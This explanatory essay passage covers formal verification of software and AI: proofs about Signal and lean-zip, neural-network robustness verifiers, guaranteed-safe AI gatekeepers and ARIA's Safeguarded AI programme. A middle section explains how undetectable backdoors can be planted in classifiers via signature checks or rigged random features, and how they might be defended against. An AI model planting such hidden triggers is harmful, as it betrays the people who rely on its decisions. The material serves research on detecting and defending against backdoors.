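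The theorem is that every run that gets past this startup code ends in a specified way. A run may instead get stuck or crash during startup, but the theorem still limits what the program can do then, such as what it can print. Zellic assumes that the processor is the same as in its test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. These conditions make the result more a demonstration that x86 proofs are possible than something a user can rely on, and Zellic calls it a research preview.

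### Proofs about the Signal protocol

On November 10 Google DeepMind announced proofs of much stronger properties. The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, as compiled for ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after a theft.

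The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a processor model that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the total, but three times as long as the C code of seL4. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the other agents could not change them once people had approved them.

Some evidence suggests that these specifications express what people wanted. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, the system identified the flaws and could not verify the protocol, whereas those versions would have passed under a vacuous specification.

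The proofs do not cover the whole library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, which leaves out group chats, among other things. Security proofs for encryption also usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and no proof checker can confirm that assumption. Less than a month later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

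Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of saying "formally verified software". He thinks the shorthand did little harm when it referred to seL4 or CompCert, because researchers had staked their reputations on the specifications and others had reviewed them for years. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and nobody reviews most of it that way. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, gives an example of the confusion the term can cause. Succinct had announced the formal verification of all the core chips in SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that programs ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton explained that the work had established some strong security properties, but only for certain parts.

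### Fuzzing a program with a proof

lean-zip is the clearest recent case of testers attacking a program that AI agents had both written and proved correct. It compresses files in the widely used zlib and ZIP formats. Ten agents built it in Lean, and one of their main theorems is that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level. This theorem would also be true of two programs that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files any smaller. Other proofs cover details of the compression method.

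*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how Claude spent a weekend looking for bugs in a zlib program that had been proved correct in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code had a proof and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modeled on known flaws in other zlib programs. After 105 million runs, it had found two bugs.

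One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program, so an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service that accepts ZIP files. Nobody had proved or even specified anything about this part of the program.

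The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum in 64 bits. If the stated size of a ZIP file's contents is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.

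The overflow is the same problem as in the summing loop, with 64 bits instead of 32. Lean's logic has whole numbers of any size and unlimited memory, which the runtime has to imitate on a machine that has neither. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, so a proof about lean-zip can't reveal a mistake in the runtime.

Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. Without knowing about the proofs, it called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analyzed. This is encouraging, but the proofs may deserve only part of the credit. Lean protects ordinary programs from most memory errors even without proofs, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem above is about getting the right data back.

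Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes another use of the proof. Agents kept rewriting lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program in Rust, although other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory. Rechecking the proof would catch an agent that sped up the program by dropping a requirement, like the one whose key-value store stopped storing values, if the proof covered that requirement.

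### Common omissions

lean-zip's two bugs came from memory limits and from supporting code. Proofs about programs often omit several other things.

Most machine models describe how each instruction changes the registers and memory but not how long it takes, so nobody can state in them that a program's running time is independent of a secret key. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions they will need next. The processor discards a wrong guess, but the guess leaves traces in its cache, and an attacker can recover secrets by measuring how quickly the processor reads certain parts of memory.

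People can prove something about timing by extending the model to record every jump the program makes and every memory address it uses. They then prove that two runs that differ only in the secret key leave the same record. Cryptographers have done this for real encryption code. The proof still depends on the record including everything an attacker can measure, and early versions of this method left out the instructions a processor runs when it wrongly predicts what the program will do next.

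Hardware faults are rarer than software bugs, but large companies run enough machines to see them regularly. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores That Don't Count* (2021) that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes calculate wrong results without warning. Attackers can also cause faults. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits flip in a neighboring row that it has no permission to change.

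In a concurrent program, several parts called threads run at the same time and share data. Suppose two threads each add 10 to an account that holds 100. If both read the balance before either writes the new one, the account ends up with 110 instead of 120. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so a fault of this kind may appear only once in months of use. The proofs about the 123 libraries and Zellic's proof assume a single thread, so they don't cover such faults.

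The table sets out these omissions, along with later changes to the program, and the usual ways of dealing with them.

| What the proof omits | How a program with a valid proof can still fail | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and other side channels | An attacker works out a secret key from the program's running time or its use of the cache | Prove that the key doesn't affect the jumps or memory addresses, and measure the timing on real machines |
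| Hardware faults | A defective core adds two numbers wrongly, or an attacker flips a bit in memory | Use error-correcting memory, and run important calculations on two machines |
| Memory limits | The program asks for more memory than the computer has, and crashes | Prove an upper limit on memory use, or test what happens when memory runs out |
| Concurrency | Two threads change the same data in an order that the model doesn't allow for | Use a model with several threads, or avoid sharing data between them |
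| Libraries and supporting code | The proved code is right, but a runtime, driver or storage layer loses or corrupts its data | Prove things about the whole compiled program, and fuzz whatever remains outside the proof |
| Later changes | An update, a different compiler or a new processor produces machine code that the proof isn't about | Recheck the proof after every change, and repeat it for each version that people run |

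## Neural networks and systems that act in the physical world

The proofs described so far are about programs that people or AI agents wrote, running on processors that people can model fairly well. A trained neural network's behavior comes from often millions of numbers, called parameters, rather than from code that someone designed for its task. A training procedure adjusted these parameters until the network did well on examples. A system that controls a dam or a power grid raises a different problem, because its safety depends on the weather and other things outside the computer.

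Calculating a network's output is simple. Each node multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds up the results, and applies a function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. People can therefore prove facts about a network as they would about any other program, but it is often unclear which facts to prove.

### What people prove about neural networks

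The usual choice is local robustness. A classifier N, which sorts images into classes, is locally robust at an image x with radius ε if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

This definition is convenient because nobody has to specify what a cat looks like. But a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can still be robust at that picture, and the proof covers only that picture. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and is provably robust at. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for networks trained to be robust. On a standard set of small pictures, one network classified 84% correctly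 and had a certified accuracy of 66% for ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%.

Local robustness does little to ensure that a network answers questions truthfully. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and completely rewording it may leave the answer unchanged, so how similar two questions are is a poor guide to whether their answers should match. A network could also give the same false answer to every version of a question. Proving that its answers are true would require a specification of which answers are true, and nobody has one for questions in general.

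One of the competition's benchmarks shows how far current methods are from this. In it, a chatbot should recognize when someone asks whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in many ways and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the much larger language model, so a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box. It also doesn't cover what the chatbot says next.

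Specifications are easier to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 networks from a prototype that advises drones how to avoid collisions. The networks' inputs describe the positions and courses of two aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports it if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover whole ranges of positions and courses.

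### How verifiers work and how far they scale

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs their sum. A verifier has to prove that the output is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method is to bound each node separately, but each is between 0 and 1, so this only proves that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second node is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

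Once each ReLU node is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But a network with n ReLU nodes can have 2^n such cases, and the collision-avoidance networks have 300 nodes each, which gives about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues' method considers a node's two states separately only when it has to, and it could ignore many of the nodes. The best current tools use graphics processors to calculate much tighter bounds, and split cases when the bounds are inconclusive.

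Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT problem translates into a network whose inputs are between 0 and 1. For the condition "x or not y or z", one node computes ReLU(y − x − z). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all of these values 0 is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and proving that no such input exists proves that the problem has no solution.

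Verifiers still do well on many networks. In the July 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far more than the roughly 13,000 in the collision-avoidance networks. But even a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, is more than 20 times as large as the largest network in the competition.

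The 94% success rate is also weak evidence about networks in everyday use, because many of the problems were designed to be solvable. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 of them. In one benchmark, a much smaller network replaces most of an object detector. Another tests whether a robot's camera still recognizes an object after moving by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimeter.

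Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. That record is impressive, but a wrong "proved" verdict is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

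A certificate would be more reliable. In each case that a split produces, a violation would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If no violation exists, multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Those numbers are the certificate, and checking them takes only arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a checker for such certificates and prove it sound. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs from every tool.

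Even a valid certificate may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it adds it last. Two machines running the same network can add numbers in different orders and so assign different classes to an input very near the boundary between two classes. One remedy is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of such code with known verdicts for testing tools that attempt this.

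### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden fault that the person who planted it can trigger at will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The network works as well on ordinary applications as one without a backdoor, so testing it on past cases doesn't reveal the backdoor.

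They proved two main results. One applies to every classifier but assumes the bank can only run the network, not look inside it. The company adds a digital signature check, which tests whether the last digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, the network reverses its decision. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, and someone who has seen some doctored applications still can't make a new one without the key. However, an expert who inspects the network might find the check.

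The stronger result holds even if the bank has the entire network and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer picks many waves at random and then learns how much weight to give each one. A dishonest trainer picks the waves so that a small secret change to the input shifts nearly all of them by half a cycle. This reverses the sign of their contributions, and so reverses the decision. The trainer does everything else honestly. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient test can distinguish these waves from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved something similar for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random nodes, under a different assumption.

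"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can find backdoors in every classifier. For some models, the paper proves a stronger result, that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects the model's weights. It does not prove this for deep networks trained in the usual way or for language models, and a clumsy attacker may still leave obvious traces. The backdoors stay hidden only as long as the cryptography is secure, so a breakthrough in codebreaking, which usually helps attackers, could help defenders here.

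The result also limits how well robustness can be verified. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for it that gives every input to a backdoored network a close neighbor in a different class. A fast verifier must certify the honest and backdoored networks about equally often, or it could be used to tell them apart. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored ones, because they aren't robust, so a verifier that is both fast and sound must fail to certify nearly all of the honest ones too. This doesn't contradict the competition results, since verifiers can take exponential time and nobody has proved that such backdoors exist for the networks in the competition.

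The bank could demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Since the trainer only has to tamper with the random choices, the proof would also need to show that these were truly random, for example because the bank supplied them. Such cryptographic proofs are still far from practical for large models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that takes just under 25 seconds to prove that an output came from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it doesn't cover training. Proving that the company followed the training procedure also wouldn't help if the bank were paying the company to choose that procedure.

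The bank could also train the network a little more to try to destroy the backdoor, but the signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can work if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the attack to withstand it.

Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older idea called random self-reducibility. For example, suppose the right answer for a whole number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. A network gives the right answer for 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it wrong at 20. To get the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 37, and runs the network on 37 and on 20 + 37 = 57. The answers are 10 and 70, and their difference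 is 60, which is 3 × 20. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the attacker can't steer the user toward a bad one. The chance of a wrong answer is at most 2%, and the user can reduce it by repeating the process and taking the most common result.

This defense doesn't require access to the network's parameters, but it depends on the true answers having a known structure. Here, the answer for a sum follows from the answers for its parts. Loan decisions and truthful answers to arbitrary questions probably have no such structure.

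### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

If people can't verify a network directly, they can still require proofs about what it does. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that even an AI whose workings nobody understands can be made to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A simple program, often called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the action if the check failed. Necula and Lee devised the same arrangement for network filters. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this approach the only path to safe and controllable AI of human-level generality.

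David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe.

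The proof can be about probabilities. Suppose a controller has to drain a reservoir from a level of 10 meters, and the dam overflows at 20. In the world model, the level falls by one meter each hour with probability 2/3 and rises by one meter with probability 1/3, because of rain. The job ends when the reservoir is empty. The specification is that the probability of an overflow must be below 0.1%. As a certificate, the controller's designer supplies a function of the level h,

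V(h) = 2^(h − 20).

If the level rises, V doubles, and if it falls, V halves. The average value of V after an hour is therefore

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V,

so on average V never increases. It starts at 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, it is never negative, and it equals 1 if the dam overflows. If the probability of an overflow were more than 1/1,024, overflows alone would push the average of V above its starting value. The probability is therefore at most 1/1,024, which is just under 0.1%.

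Like a loop invariant, V lets the checker examine only a single step, however long the process runs. For a complicated controller, such as a neural network, people may not be able to write down a suitable V. But they can train a second network to serve as V and then check that it meets the conditions, so they don't have to trust the training.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubted that anyone, including AI, could find the proofs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several such opinions, including that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries have weakened that objection for ordinary software, but it is still reasonable for large neural networks. A gatekeeper avoids much of the difficulty because it only needs a proof about the proposed action.

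Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that results from a series of individually harmless actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of AI agents, found that monitoring agents as they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that it gives guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to agents completing their tasks safely. A certificate like V covers the whole process, but it requires a world model of that process.

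The specification is easy to write for a reservoir and very hard for an assistant that gives medical advice. Even the reservoir's specification requires a choice, because heavy rain might cause an overflow whatever the controller does. One option the proponents suggest is to limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The survey found that automatic translations of requirements often change their meaning, as they do with program specifications.

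The most serious objections are about the world model. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, published in 2024, Andrew Dickson argued roughly as follows:

1. A proof about an AI's effects needs rules for how the world behaves.
2. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules.
3. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which would be very hard to get.
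4. Therefore strong guarantees about AI in the real world are not practical.

The reservoir example shows how much can depend on one number. If rain raises the level half the time, rather than a third of the time as assumed, the real probability of an overflow is 50%, not 0.1%. The proof is still valid, but only for the lower assumed rainfall.

Proponents reply that a world model can allow for ignorance. Suppose the designer assumes only that the chance of a rise is at most 40% in any hour, and that it may vary from hour to hour. Replacing the 2 in V with 1.5 gives a certificate that is valid in every such case, and the probability of an overflow is then at most 1.5^(−10), or about 1.7%. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes much less. A monitor can also compare the model with the observed levels. If the level rose in nine of the first ten hours, which has a probability below 0.2% under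 the model, the monitor could switch to a backup controller that opens an emergency spillway.

This answers Dickson's argument for some systems. A guarantee doesn't need complete rules, because a model that covers a wide enough range of possibilities can be true without being complete. But the range has to include whatever goes wrong, and no proof can show that it does. The designer may have left out earthquakes, a jammed gate or a broken sensor. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried that a revision of fundamental physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, but that seems a smaller danger to a dam than any of these. Engineers know a good deal about how reservoirs fail, so the approach looks promising for reservoirs.

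Formal verification looks much less promising for biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says one class of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but says this can't replace other work on AI safety. The speaker also thinks AI restricted to uses with proofs couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

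Some proponents would deal with the competition by law. *Provably Safe AI* proposes making it illegal to release human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from proofs about a model of the body, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs. The talk also suggests using software to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and prove the program correct. Its example is a network that adds numbers, and it is unclear whether the method would work for a network that holds a conversation.

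### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

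ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a team to train specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary models would probably soon be able to do the same work. The £18 million set aside for the team went instead to software tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.

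ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She therefore aims to make society more resilient instead. Eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

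The change moves most of the new work to systems whose world model describes a processor and a network connection, where Dickson's objections matter least. It isn't evidence that he was right, because ARIA didn't cite the failure of proofs about the physical world as a reason for it. The teams already working on physical systems can finish their projects. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
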